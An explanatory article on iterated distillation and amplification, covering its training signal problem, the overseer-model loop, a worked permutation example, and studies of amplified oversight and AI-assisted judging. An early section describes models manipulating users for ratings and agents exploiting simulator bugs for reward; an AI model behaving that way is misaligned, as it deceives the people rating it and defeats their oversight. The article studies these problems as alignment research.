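# The iterated distillation and amplification training loop

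## What problem is the loop meant to solve, and what are its parts?

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), also called iterated amplification, is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence systems on tasks too complex for any one person to do or check. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed it between 2016 and 2018, in part at the University of California, Berkeley, and later at OpenAI. In each round of the training loop, a person works on a hard question with the help of many copies of an AI model, and together they reach a better answer than the model could by itself. Engineers then train a new model to give answers of that quality on its own. The new model becomes the person's assistant, and the loop starts again. Christiano hoped the model would end up far more capable than the person who supervised the start of training, while still trying to do what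 people want.

### Where a training signal comes from

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers to improve the behaviour, which requires some measure of improvement. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) calls this measure the "training signal" and notes that machine learning usually takes it as given, even though it has to come from somewhere.

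There are two common ways to use such a signal. In supervised learning, the model sees inputs paired with correct outputs, called labels, and training makes it more likely to produce those outputs. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts, receives a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. Often nobody can write a formula for the reward, but engineers can train a second model, called a reward model, to score behaviour as a person would. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets out a research programme in which the reward model learns from users' feedback and then supplies the rewards for RL.

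Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by who or what can provide the signal. For some tasks a program can do it, for example by counting the score in a game of Go or checking whether a list of numbers is in order. For many others a person can do it, either by demonstrating the task (labelling an image, steering a robot) or by judging the model's attempts. And then there are tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A single person cannot perform these, and cannot take in enough of the relevant information to judge someone else's performance either. The paper gives an example of each kind of task for both ways of training:

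| | A program can score it | A person can demonstrate or judge it | No single person can do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

In 2018 the three researchers knew of no general method for the right-hand column.

In their example, a city wants a model to compare two designs for a public transport system. Developers could train the model to imitate human judgments of such designs, but those judgments may be very far from optimal, and the model would learn the same errors. They could instead collect data on how transit systems fare over the long run and train the model to predict that, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. People could eventually recognise the outcome as good or bad, so a training signal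 exists in principle, but it comes much too slowly to learn from.

### Why an easier signal is risky

The usual solution is to use a proxy that is quick to measure and tends to go along with the real goal. Christiano and his co-authors discuss user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The two probably move together under ordinary conditions, but RL searches for whatever behaviour earns the highest score, and some behaviour that earns high satisfaction ratings has nothing to do with benefit. The model may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving good ratings. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

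The problem also arises when a program does the scoring. An RL agent in a simulated environment can collect reward by exploiting a bug in the simulator. In a game, engineers can usually spot this and fix the bug. With economic policy or network security, they may have no independent way to tell when a high-scoring solution fails to achieve the intended goal.

Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy, who summarised Christiano's proposal in 2018, described the resulting choice as a trade-off between alignment and capability. A system is aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. Its capability is what it can do when it tries. Capability is not a single scale, since two systems may each be better at different things. Cotra's example is a personal assistant. In it, a model could become far better at the job than any human if its developers could specify exactly what good assistance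 is. In practice they can't, so they have to choose among imperfect training methods.

Broad methods leave the model free to find its own strategies. In broad RL, people occasionally reward the model based on how satisfied they are with the eventual consequences of its actions. This can produce abilities that no human has, but the reward is still a proxy, and Cotra warned that even an almost correct proxy might have a disastrous optimum. A form of inverse reinforcement learning instead has the model infer people's deep long-term values from their behaviour. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would solve the problem. It requires a model of human cognition good enough to predict what people would prefer without their cognitive limits, but nobody observes those preferences directly, so there is nothing to check the predictions against.

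Narrow methods keep the model close to what people already do. Imitation learning trains it to act as an expert would. Narrow RL rewards each action by how reasonable it looks to a person, without waiting for the consequences. Narrow inverse RL infers only people's near-term aims. Staying within the range of known human behaviour lowers the risk of misalignment, though it does not remove it. It also means the model gains few abilities that the expert lacks.

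The boundary between narrow and broad RL is not sharp. Suppose the reward for each step is the change in a human judge's rating of the situation, V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t), where V(s_t) is the rating at time t. When these rewards are added up over T steps, the intermediate ratings cancel, which leaves V(s_T) − V(s_0). The starting rating is fixed, so a model that maximises the total is maximising how good the final situation looks to the judge, and over a long enough time this is broad RL again. The method stays narrow when the time horizon is short and the judge understands the actions well enough not to have to guess their merit from visible results. A narrow method is therefore only as good as its judge, so IDA keeps the training narrow and tries to improve the judge.

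### The parts of the loop

The overseer in IDA, written H, is the person, model or procedure that assigns subtasks, combines the results and so defines what counts as a good answer. In most descriptions, H is a human expert. Round n of training produces a fast model, X_n, and engineers can run many copies of it at once.

Amplification builds a slower, more capable system from the overseer, H, and many calls to the current model, X_n. This system is called the amplified overseer, Amp_n. In the transit case, H might ask one copy of X_n to compare how useful the two designs are, another to compare their total costs, and a third to search for risks. H then decides how to weigh the answers. Splitting a question into subquestions whose answers help with the whole is called decomposition, and it is the form of amplification that Christiano and colleagues used.

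Distillation is the step in the other direction. Engineers train a fast model to reproduce what the amplified overseer produces, or to earn high ratings from it. One amplification followed by one distillation makes a round. At the very beginning there is no model worth consulting, so Amp_0 is simply H alone, and the sequence runs as follows:

- H alone (Amp_0) supplies the training signal for X_1.
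- H with copies of X_1 (Amp_1) supplies the training signal for X_2.
- H with copies of X_2 (Amp_2) supplies the training signal for X_3, and so on, with X_(n+1) always learning from Amp_n.

The first overseer is whoever or whatever acts as H in the first round. This role is especially important because no trained model can help yet.

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, explain the names "amplification" and "distillation". Amplification increases what the model can do, because a model that can answer only easy questions directly can help answer harder ones when they are broken into easier ones. "Distillation" is an older machine learning term for training a small neural network to imitate a large one, or a group of networks. In IDA, the large, slow system is the overseer working with copies of the model, and distillation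 replaces it with a single call to a new model.

Unlike in ordinary RL, nobody writes down a reward function for the loop to maximise, which bears directly on the problem of proxies. According to Christiano and colleagues, the objective is implicit in the way H coordinates the copies. In the transit example, H has to decide how to compare benefits to different groups and which risks are acceptable, and these are value judgments as much as factual ones. The model is supposed to learn such judgments as it becomes more competent, so that a highly capable model never pursues a crude target. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the overseer's judgment, because the loop contains no outside standard that would expose the mistake if H weighed the subanswers badly.

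IDA is also meant only for certain tasks. Evans and colleagues intended it for tasks where the aim is to outperform humans or solve especially hard instances, and where people cannot supply enough demonstrations or rewards at that level. People must also have some high-level understanding of the task and be able to demonstrate or reward easy instances of it. OpenAI gives the example of network security. A person cannot oversee every detail of a network's defence, but may well be able to split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how these could interact. The job is split further until the questions are small enough to answer directly, such as whether a line in a log file looks suspicious. IDA does not cover tasks that nobody knows how to break up, or whose smallest pieces are still too hard for a person.

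### How the proposal developed

Christiano published the first explicit version of the loop in February 2016 under the name ALBA, and argued that each agent in the sequence would inherit its alignment from the one before. In the version in his 2017 slides, *Scalable AI control*, an expert trains a weak RL agent, the expert and the agent then work together and think for longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats. The slides also include a goal that shaped the later work, which is that an aligned system should be nearly as efficient as the unaligned system it replaces, because otherwise developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment.

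In March 2017 Christiano restated the scheme in a post, "Benign model-free RL". "Benign" was his word at the time for roughly what "aligned" means here, and model-free RL is reinforcement learning in which the agent learns what to do without building an explicit model of its environment to plan with. The post treated ALBA as one implementation of a more general strategy, which Christiano considered much more important than ALBA itself. That October, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compared the idea to DeepMind's Go-playing program and used the name "iterated capability amplification". Like AlphaGo Zero, the scheme trains a fast model to predict the results of a slow process that relies on that model.

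The name IDA comes from Cotra's summary, which habryka (2018) shared on the online forum LessWrong on 5 March 2018 in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*. In October, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published a paper that tested a version of the loop on small algorithmic problems. The paper uses the shorter name "Iterated Amplification", as does *Iterated Amplification*, a collection of posts that Christiano (2018) began to publish on 29 October. The names refer to the same basic loop, although the details vary between texts.

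The loop's parts can vary because Christiano defined the proposal very generally. He defined iterated amplification as any procedure that increases an agent's capability, paired with any procedure that uses a strong expert to train an efficient agent, with each procedure's output serving as the other's input. Decomposition is the main candidate for the amplification half, but he allowed for many alternatives. In his overview of the collection, he similarly describes "Benign model-free RL" as an outline into which one can substitute arbitrary algorithms.

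This generality drew the complaint that it was hard to see which alignment proposals did not count as amplification. Christiano gave debate as an example. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which on its face lacks the two-part structure, though he expected debate and iterated amplification to succeed or fail together. He meant the definition mainly as a tool for analysis. It divides the problem of training an aligned system into two subproblems that each look easier than the whole, though he expected one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty.

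## What happens in one round?

Christiano's general definition doesn't specify what kind of task the model learns, how the overseer uses it, or how the next model learns from the result. A round is easiest to follow in the version Christiano and colleagues used for their 2018 experiments. In that version, the model learned to answer questions, and the overseer, H, delegated subquestions to it. The next model learned by supervised learning, with the answers from H and its assistants as labels.

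### The steps

The loop starts with an overseer, H, and a collection of questions to draw from. If X_n is the current model, the next round goes as follows:

1. Draw a question, Q, from the collection. (Input: the collection. Output: one question.)
2. Give Q to H. H writes a subquestion, a copy of X_n answers it, and H reads the answer before writing the next subquestion. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H writes a final answer, A. In the very first round there is no model to call, so H writes A unaided. (Input: Q. Output: A.)
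3. Store Q and A as a pair, and return to step 1 until there are enough pairs to train on. (Input: single answers. Output: a set of training data.)
4. Train X_(n+1) to produce A when it receives only Q. (Input: the training data. Output: a new model.)
5. Put X_(n+1) in the place of X_n and start the next round. (Input: the new model. Output: a more capable amplified overseer, Amp_(n+1).)

Step 2 is slow because H has to think, and because a subquestion often depends on the answer to the one before, so the calls cannot all run at once. The model produced by step 4 is fast because it answers the same question in a single call. Training it also takes time, but engineers do that once per round, whereas the amplified overseer has to work through subquestions for every new question. The difference in speed can be large. In AlphaGo Zero, according to *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*,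 the slow process was 1,600 steps of search before each move.

No step compares A with a known correct answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes A as the user's guess, which the next system trains on as an approximation of the truth. The quality of the guess depends on both H's judgment and how reliable X_n is on the pieces.

Step 2 follows the same procedure in every round, so *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) treats amplification as one fixed operation that applies to any model. The improvement comes from the model that H consults, so H does not need to become smarter from round to round.

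### A worked example: powers of a permutation

One of the five tasks in the 2018 experiments is small enough to follow by hand. A permutation of a set of numbers sends each number to some number in the set, and never sends two numbers to the same place. Let σ (sigma) be this permutation of the numbers 1 to 8:

- 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1
- 6 → 7 → 8 → 6

So σ(1) = 2, and σ(5) = 1. The k-th power of σ applies it k times. For example, σ^3(1) = 4. The task is to compute σ^k(x) for any power k from 2 to 63. The experiment used random permutations, so the model could not just memorise one. The permutations grew from 8 numbers to 64 during training.

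A short computer program took the place of a human overseer. This H has two rules for breaking up a question, one for even powers and one for odd powers:

- σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))
- σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

H applies half of the steps, then the other half, and then one more step if the power is odd. H may also look up σ(x) for one number at a time, which Christiano and colleagues call a "primitive question". A lookup reads the value directly from the data and is always correct, whereas a copy of the model may be wrong. H never sees the whole permutation and learns about it only through these lookups. The model receives the whole permutation as a list of pairs with each question.

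H uses a rule only once per question and does not split the subquestions further, so the first round covers little. To compute σ^2(x) or σ^3(x), H needs only lookups. For example, σ^3(1) = σ(σ(σ(1))) = σ(σ(2)) = σ(3) = 4. To compute σ^4(x), H would have to ask a subquestion about σ^2, which nobody can answer yet. So H, working alone, supplies answers for powers 2 and 3, and engineers train X_1 on them.

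In round 2, H can ask copies of X_1 for second and third powers, which lets H compute powers 4 to 7. To find σ^6(1), H asks for σ^3(1) and receives 4, then asks for σ^3(4) and receives 2, so σ^6(1) = 2. Similarly, σ^6(2) = σ^3(σ^3(2)) = σ^3(5) = 3. Engineers store these and many similar answers, and train X_2 on them.

Round 3 covers powers 8 to 15, which includes the question "What is σ^13(1)?" Since 13 is 6 + 6 + 1, Amp_2 works through it like this:

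1. H asks a copy of X_2 for σ^6(1). The copy answers 2.
2. H asks a copy of X_2 for σ^6(2). The copy answers 3.
3. H looks up σ(3) and finds 4.
4. H gives the final answer, σ^13(1) = 4.

H could ask about σ^6(2) only after learning that 2 was the answer to its question about σ^6(1). If the copy had wrongly answered 5, H would have asked about σ^6(5) next and reached a wrong result even if the reply to that question was correct. The training data for X_3 contains only the original question and the answer 4.

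The remaining rounds follow the same pattern:

| Round | Who supplies the answers | New powers | Powers H asks the model for | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amp_0 (H alone) | 2–3 | none | X_1, powers up to 3 |
| 2 | Amp_1 | 4–7 | 2–3 | X_2, powers up to 7 |
| 3 | Amp_2 | 8–15 | 4–7 | X_3, powers up to 15 |
| 4 | Amp_3 | 16–31 | 8–15 | X_4, powers up to 31 |
| 5 | Amp_4 | 32–63 | 16–31 | X_5, powers up to 63 |

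In general, if X_n can handle every power up to K, then Amp_n can handle every power up to 2K + 1. After n rounds, the model can handle every power up to 2^(n+1) − 1, which is 63 for n = 5.

Without the trained models, H would have to answer σ^63(x) by splitting the question all the way down to lookups. It would split into two questions about power 31, then four about power 15, eight about power 7 and sixteen about power 3. H would have to apply its rules 31 times and make 63 lookups. With X_4, Amp_4 needs only two model calls and one lookup, and after round 5 the new model answers in a single call. Each further round would roughly double the size of the full tree of questions but leave the work for one amplified answer unchanged. After 20 rounds the highest power would be 2,097,151, and an amplified answer would still take two calls and a lookup, provided that a fast model could learn to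 answer such questions at all.

Each round of IDA adds a single layer on top of what the model already does in one step, so IDA never has to build a full tree, which can require a number of calls that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Evans and colleagues regard this as a key property of the method.

The model must have practised the subquestions that H will ask. For example, X_2 can help with σ^13(1) only if its training included sixth powers. The experimenters therefore picked one of the five ranges at random and then a power within it, so that easy questions came up often enough. If they had drawn k evenly from 2 to 63, only 2 of the 62 possible powers would have fallen in the lowest range, on which all the others depend, and more than half would have fallen in the highest. Sampling this way takes one line of code for permutations. For realistic tasks, Christiano and colleagues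 point out, the designer would start from the questions people care about and then have to work out which subquestions to add to the collection.

### How the real experiment differed

The experimenters trained one model continuously on all five ranges of powers from the start, so the sequence of separate models from X_1 to X_5 is an idealisation. At first the model answered at random, so H received useless replies to most of its subquestions and produced useless labels for the higher powers. Only the labels for powers 2 and 3 were reliable, because H could work those out from lookups. Once the model had learned them, the labels for powers 4 to 7 became reliable, and so on up the table. The experimenters did not have to schedule the rounds, because the order follows from which questions depend on which.

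Evans and colleagues also present the loop in separate stages, which they say simplifies the exposition; in practice, all the stages would happen in parallel. In their version, the model first learns a base case from solutions to the easiest problems, and a recursive step from human demonstrations of how to split harder problems and combine the results. Amplification and distillation then alternate. OpenAI's account has similar stages.

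The worked example also assumes that each model learns to match the amplified overseer perfectly. The real model was always somewhat less accurate than the overseer, although it ended up close in accuracy to a model trained on the correct answers.

### When there is no answer key

With permutations, anyone who doubts that σ^13(1) = 4 can count thirteen steps along the arrows. The comparison of the two public transport designs has no such quick check. Christiano and colleagues split the question into several layers of subquestions. In shortened form, their tree looks like this:

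- Which design is more useful?
  - Which routes and groups of users does each design serve well or badly, and what matters most to those users?
  - How many people will want to travel, and can the system carry them through its bottlenecks?
  - How do average speeds and waiting times compare, and how often will the service be down?
- Which design costs less in total?
  - What did comparable projects cost to build, and how does this one differ from them?
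  - What will maintenance cost over the years?
  - What are the effects on the landscape, on social life and on people who live near the construction?
  - How should the city weigh costs now against costs later?
- What risks or problems could each design run into?

The loop would work its way up this tree from the bottom. The plans for a transit system might fill a hundred pages, more than H can take in at once, but H can look at small parts of them. Reading one timetable plays the same role as looking up σ(3). In an early round, H might answer unaided how often trains run on a particular line, and the model would learn to answer questions of that size. Some rounds later, H could forecast passenger numbers by asking one copy of the model for current usage, another to correct for errors in how the city counts passengers, and another to extrapolate the trend. Later still, H could ask for the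 forecast as a single subquestion when comparing the usefulness of the two designs. It may be hard to tell beforehand how much help such a forecast needs, whereas in the permutation task the power alone determines the round in which a question can be answered.

The larger difference is in how H combines the answers. Suppose the copies report that design A would carry more passengers, while design B would be cheaper and serve a badly connected district better. Given the same evidence, an overseer who cares most about total ridership would choose A, while one who cares most about isolated residents would choose B. H's choice becomes the label for the next model. In the permutation task, H has no comparable choice because every correct program returns 4.

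Value judgments like this also arise lower in the tree. Weighing present costs against later ones splits into questions about the interest rate on the city's debt, the returns on other uses of the money, and how much people care about the future for its own sake. The interest rate is a matter of fact, but the last question is about values, and if H delegates it, the reply will reflect how H settled similar questions in earlier rounds. A judgment that H made early on, perhaps in a quite different context, can therefore affect the choice of a transit system many rounds later without H ever looking at it again. Christiano and his co-authors expect that the model could eventually help combine the considerations as well, which would extend the influence of those early judgments.

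### What happens to the tree of subquestions

Step 4 trains the new model on questions and final answers, without the subquestions, so it can learn any way of getting from question to answer. Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training" and that the trained model might solve the task "in a totally different way". They kept full transcripts of some of H's work, including every subquestion and reply, but used them to train a separate model that imitates H.

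The permutation σ shows what a different method could be. The number 1 lies on a cycle of length 5, so every five steps lead back to 1, and σ^k(1) depends only on the remainder when k is divided by 5. Both 13 and 63 leave a remainder of 3, so σ^13(1) = σ^63(1) = σ^3(1) = 4. H's two rules don't use cycles, and H would have trouble finding them because it sees only one arrow at a time. The model receives the whole list of arrows. If it learned to measure cycles, its answers would match H's labels on every question even though it didn't use halving.

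*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) provides some direct evidence on how trained networks handle tasks of this sort. The researchers trained language models to track a handful of objects through a series of rearrangements, then examined the networks' internal activity. They found no sign that the models applied the rearrangements one after another, which is the obvious method. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, the pairs into fours and so on, much like H's halving rules. Others first computed whether the whole series amounted to an even or an odd number of swaps, which rules out some outcomes, and then chose among the remaining ones by a similar grouping. Which method a model learned was largely a matter of chance, and it sometimes made a considerable difference to accuracy on long sequences. The models trained on correct answers throughout,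 so this was not an experiment with IDA, but it shows that two models trained on the same task can learn different internal procedures, which can fail in different places.

Christiano and his co-authors count this freedom as an advantage. People can often divide a problem into easier parts, but solving the parts separately may be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. A decomposition that is too slow to use in practice can still produce good labels, and the model may find a faster method. In the transit case, the trained model might reach a verdict without estimating ridership and cost separately. The drawback is that a person can approve every step H took without having examined the steps inside the model. H could work through the same question again and produce a set of reasons, but these may not be the reasons behind the model's answer.

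There is also no guarantee that a faster route exists. Evans and colleagues give the example of multiplying large whole numbers. A person can demonstrate how to split a problem (8 × 17 is 8 × 10 plus 8 × 7) until only single digits and multiples of ten remain. The tree of small multiplications gives the right result, but a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in one call, even from correct examples. They warn that, in general, no model can compress an exponentially large tree of calls into a single call. A good approximation is still possible, as in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by a similar loop. In a single step, its network plays both games impressively by human standards, though not perfectly, and it plays far better when it can also search.

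## How can an overseer with copies of the model judge better than the model alone?

Other trained models, like AlphaZero's network, may do better with several calls than with one. In IDA, H decides how to use those calls. In the permutation example, H delegated by asking subquestions in turn, but the loop allows other arrangements. The arrangements differ mainly in how much H has to read and plan.

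### Ways to build the amplified overseer

Delegation suits questions whose structure H understands, because H still has to find a useful first question to ask, notice when a reply looks wrong and know how the replies fit together.

In 2017 Christiano suggested a looser arrangement, in which H thinks about a question for an hour and may consult the model thousands of times. H's conclusion is the output of Amp_n. In the transit case, H might ask for a forecast of passenger numbers, find it implausible, have fifty more copies redo it under different assumptions, and then decide that cost matters more. H doesn't need to plan these steps beforehand. But 2,000 consultations in an hour would leave H less than two seconds for each reply, so copies of the model would have to summarise most of the replies.

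Other designs keep the work in an external workspace, to which many workers make small changes. ALBA, the first version of the loop, used a design of this kind called annotated functional programming, which Christiano later developed into "meta-execution". In meta-execution, software stores the task as a tree of short messages and repeatedly prompts a copy of the model for the next step, rather than directly for the answer. The copy sees only a few messages at a time. It can open another message, send a question to a new copy, or answer the question it was given. Each of these operations uses one unit of a budget, which might be a billion units for the whole task, and a copy that sends a question must pass on part of its own budget. Each operation produces a new version of the data instead of overwriting the old one, so a copy never has to work out what else relies on the data it is changing.

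*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, compares many such designs. Ought imagined solving hard problems with workers who each have 15 minutes. It notes that in plain delegation, a mistake by the worker at the top makes the whole answer wrong, and so can an uncaught mistake lower down. Ought therefore describes workspaces that stay open after the first answer. The answer starts as "I don't know", and each worker makes one small improvement. When an answer changes, software marks as outdated any workspace that used it, and somebody revises that workspace.

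H can also let the model answer and only rate the result, after another copy of the model has pointed out flaws. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify it, but if a critic model points to a few lines, they can quickly judge whether those lines contain a flaw. The model then does the hardest part of the work, which is finding the flaw. However, H sees only the flaws the critic finds. Omissions from the contract may be especially easy to overlook, since there is no line to point to. If H cannot tell whether a criticism is correct, another copy can criticise the criticism, which leads to debate.

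Google DeepMind uses the term "amplified oversight" for the general aim of such methods. A person should be able to give feedback on an AI system's output that is as good as if that person:

- understood all the reasons why the system produced the output, and
- had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision.

This standard is demanding and hard to test, because producing the ideal feedback for comparison would take unlimited time to reflect, which nobody has. A single round of IDA has to meet a much weaker standard.

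### The copies only have to help a little

Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that a human can coordinate several copies of the model to perform better than a single copy. Amp_n must outperform one copy of X_n, not just H working without help. If X_n alone did better than Amp_n, the training data would teach the next model to give worse answers.

The copies only need to help "at all", even if they work together inefficiently. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the next model can still learn from the better answers, even though they took ten times the computation. H can combine the subanswers simply by giving them to one last copy of the model and asking it the original question. As long as the subanswers are of some use, this copy will do better than one that never saw them.

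Christiano and colleagues compare coordinating copies of a model to organising a team of people. They argue that coordinating copies is easier because the copies can be inefficient, can work one after another, and have no competing interests.

A company could not pay ten salaries for 10% more output, but IDA can use ten copies of a model for a gain that small during training. The argument is sound, but distillation can easily erase a small gain. Suppose one copy scores 100 on some scale and the amplified overseer scores 110. If distillation keeps less than about 91% of the amplified score, the new model scores below 100, worse than the copy it started from. The overseer therefore has to outperform a single copy by more than distillation loses.

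Human teams also struggle with work that must be done one step after another. This matters less for copies of a model, because each can start when the one before it has finished. But a long chain of steps has more chances for error. If each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and the answer depends on every step, a chain of 100 steps gives the right answer only about 37% of the time. In the permutation experiment, the amplified overseer was slightly less accurate on each range of powers than the model was on the range below, because it needed several correct replies to produce one correct answer. H can ask for checks along the way, though these help less if the checking copy tends to make the same mistakes as the copy it checks.

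The claim about competing interests is less secure. Training rewards each copy only for solving the problem in front of it, so nobody has to manage careers, office politics or conflicting preferences. This assumes the model picked up no other aims in training, which is part of what the loop has to establish. The comparison with a team also leaves out the advantage of having members who know different things. One of ten engineers may remember that a certain tunnel floods every spring, but ten copies of a model have the same training, so if one has never come across that fact, neither have the others.

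Christiano and his co-authors point out that human organisations often far outperform individuals despite their difficulties. That makes the assumption plausible, but it gives little indication of how much of an organisation's success comes from combining different kinds of expertise, which copies of one model cannot supply.

### Long documents and problems that do not split

In the transit example, H judges a hundred-page plan by looking at small parts of it. This works only if H can break a question such as "what are the largest risks when implementing this design?" into smaller ones without seeing every page, and can keep going until the remaining questions depend on isolated facts. Christiano and his co-authors hope this will work in general but have not shown it, since their experiments used small, regular data.

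In Ought's version, H works with pointers, which are references to data that a worker can open or pass on unopened. A worker who opens a book sees its first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. Workers can sort a list of a million entries without any of them seeing the whole list, because each can compare two entries and pass the rest along. Workers who can use pointers and delegate to one another can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can, though not necessarily in a reasonable time.

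A recent experiment with language models gives this idea some support. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a long text outside the model and let the model write programs to inspect it, split it up and call itself on the pieces. The system handled texts more than ten times as long as the model could read at once. With GPT-5, its median advantage across four kinds of long-text task was 26% over a method of comparable cost that condenses the text to fit, and 130% over another system that could also make calls on subproblems. The way the system divided up the text evidently mattered a great deal, since being able to delegate was not enough on its own.

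Some problems are hard to divide because the difficulty lies in how the parts relate. Suppose page 12 of a transit plan assumes trains of ten carriages, while page 80 describes platforms that fit eight. Workers who each check one page will find nothing, because neither page is wrong by itself. Checking all 4,950 pairs of pages in a hundred-page plan would catch this contradiction but could miss one that involves three pages. H could do better by asking one worker to list the assumptions about train length and another to compare them, but H would have to suspect the problem first. Ought raises the same worry about large trees of workers, in which every step can look reasonable while the overall result is wrong. It suggests letting H inspect the entire tree as data, but doubts that workers who each see a small part of a computation can reason well about all of it.

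People and models can also make some judgments that they cannot explain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions conclusions that rest on statistical patterns in a large body of data, or on concepts learned from experience that have no short description. H cannot break such a judgment into subquestions. If delegation is the only form of amplification, Amp_n does no better than a single copy, and the loop makes no progress on that kind of problem. An awkward or inefficient split is acceptable in IDA, but a problem with no useful split needs a different method, such as making several attempts at the whole problem.

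### Amplification without a human

Christiano's general definition of amplification does not require a person, so one alternative is to let the model reason for longer. A language model can write out intermediate steps and use them as notes for the next step, much as one worker in Ought's scheme leaves notes for another. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that can also delegate subproblems to itself, as H delegates them to copies of the model. It pauses, opens a fresh context for the subproblem, and receives only the answer back.

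A procedure that needs no decomposition is to sample several answers and select the best. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, studied how much a model gains from this when the selector is itself unreliable. They left the model's weights unchanged, so the study tests amplification without distillation. The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that hidden tests score automatically. For each task it ran as follows:

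1. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, made eight independent attempts at a repair.
2. A committee of model calls acting as critics accepted or rejected each attempt.
3. Further calls compared the surviving attempts in pairs, and the attempt that won the most pairings became the final answer.
4. The researchers ran the hidden tests on that answer. The selector had no access to the results.

A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and the selected attempts solved 76.4%. A perfect selector would have reached 79.0%, the share of tasks on which at least one of the eight attempts was correct. Selection therefore gained 9.4 of the 12 percentage points available. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the same approach raised accuracy from 48.8% to 71.2%, and a perfect selector would have reached 75.0%. It raised the success rate on difficult formal proofs from 19.5% to 25.0%, but this gain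 could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

Sunkaraneni and colleagues distinguish between producing a good answer and recognising it. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − q)^k, which is about 17% for q = 0.2 and k = 8. More attempts reduce this chance further, but the selector still can't tell from them which attempt is right. Suppose one of 1,000 possible answers is wrong, the rest are correct, and the model picks among them at random. Nearly every attempt will be correct, but the selector can't identify the wrong answer from the attempts alone, however many there are. It needs another kind of information, such as the result of running the code.

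A weak signal is enough if the selector can use it many times. Suppose a critic never rejects a good answer and rejects a bad one with probability at least b, and a comparator prefers a good answer to a bad one with probability at least 1/2 + d. With m critic calls per answer and r votes per pair, the chance of a wrong choice in one step is at most

(1 − q)^k + k²(1 − b)^m · exp(−2rd²).

The last factor shrinks as the number of votes grows, even when d is small. If a comparator is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 votes will be right about 98% of the time. But this result requires independent votes, and repeated calls to the same model may repeat the same mistake. If the comparator is right only 40% of the time on some kind of question, a majority of 101 votes will be wrong about 98% of the time. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found cases in which a comparator with a misleading signal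 made the results worse than no selection.

The selector did better when the comparator had access to the surrounding code. With the attempts of another model, Qwen3.6-27B, held fixed, this access raised the share of solved tasks from 67.0% to 69.6%. More votes helped only a little. On the GPT-5.4 nano attempts, the share was 75.48% with one vote per pair, at a cost of $0.97 per task, and 76.16% with three votes, at $1.10.

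The remaining errors came mostly from the attempts themselves. In 89% of the tasks that the full system failed, none of the eight attempts was correct, and doubling the attempts to sixteen raised the ceiling only from 79.0% to 79.2%. More attempts and better judging cannot help with a task that the model has no chance of solving in a single call, but decomposing the task sometimes can. In the permutation example, asking X_2 for σ^13(1) a hundred times would produce a hundred guesses, but H could reach the answer with two easier questions and a lookup.

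### Does AI assistance improve human judgments?

Software repairs can be checked with tests, but the tasks for which Christiano designed IDA need a person to judge, and that person may not benefit from the help. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, people caught more bugs in model-written code when they had a critic model that McAleese and colleagues trained in 2024. But Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, point out that the people and the critic together did no better than the critic alone. The critic improved the human judgments, but IDA needs a person with the model's help to judge better than the model alone.

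Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had online workers and an AI rater judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The AI rater was itself an amplified system. It split each sentence into claims and searched the web for evidence on each one. It did this 50 times, took the majority verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The AI was more accurate than the workers overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of the workers was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers gave those sentences to people and left the rest to the AI.

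| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Only one of the nine kinds of AI assistance tested on the uncertain sentences significantly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed people search results and quoted evidence but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong, the evidence did no measurable harm. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, because they relied on it too much. For IDA, this suggests that H should ask the copies for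 evidence and reach the verdict alone, at least on questions where the model is often wrong.

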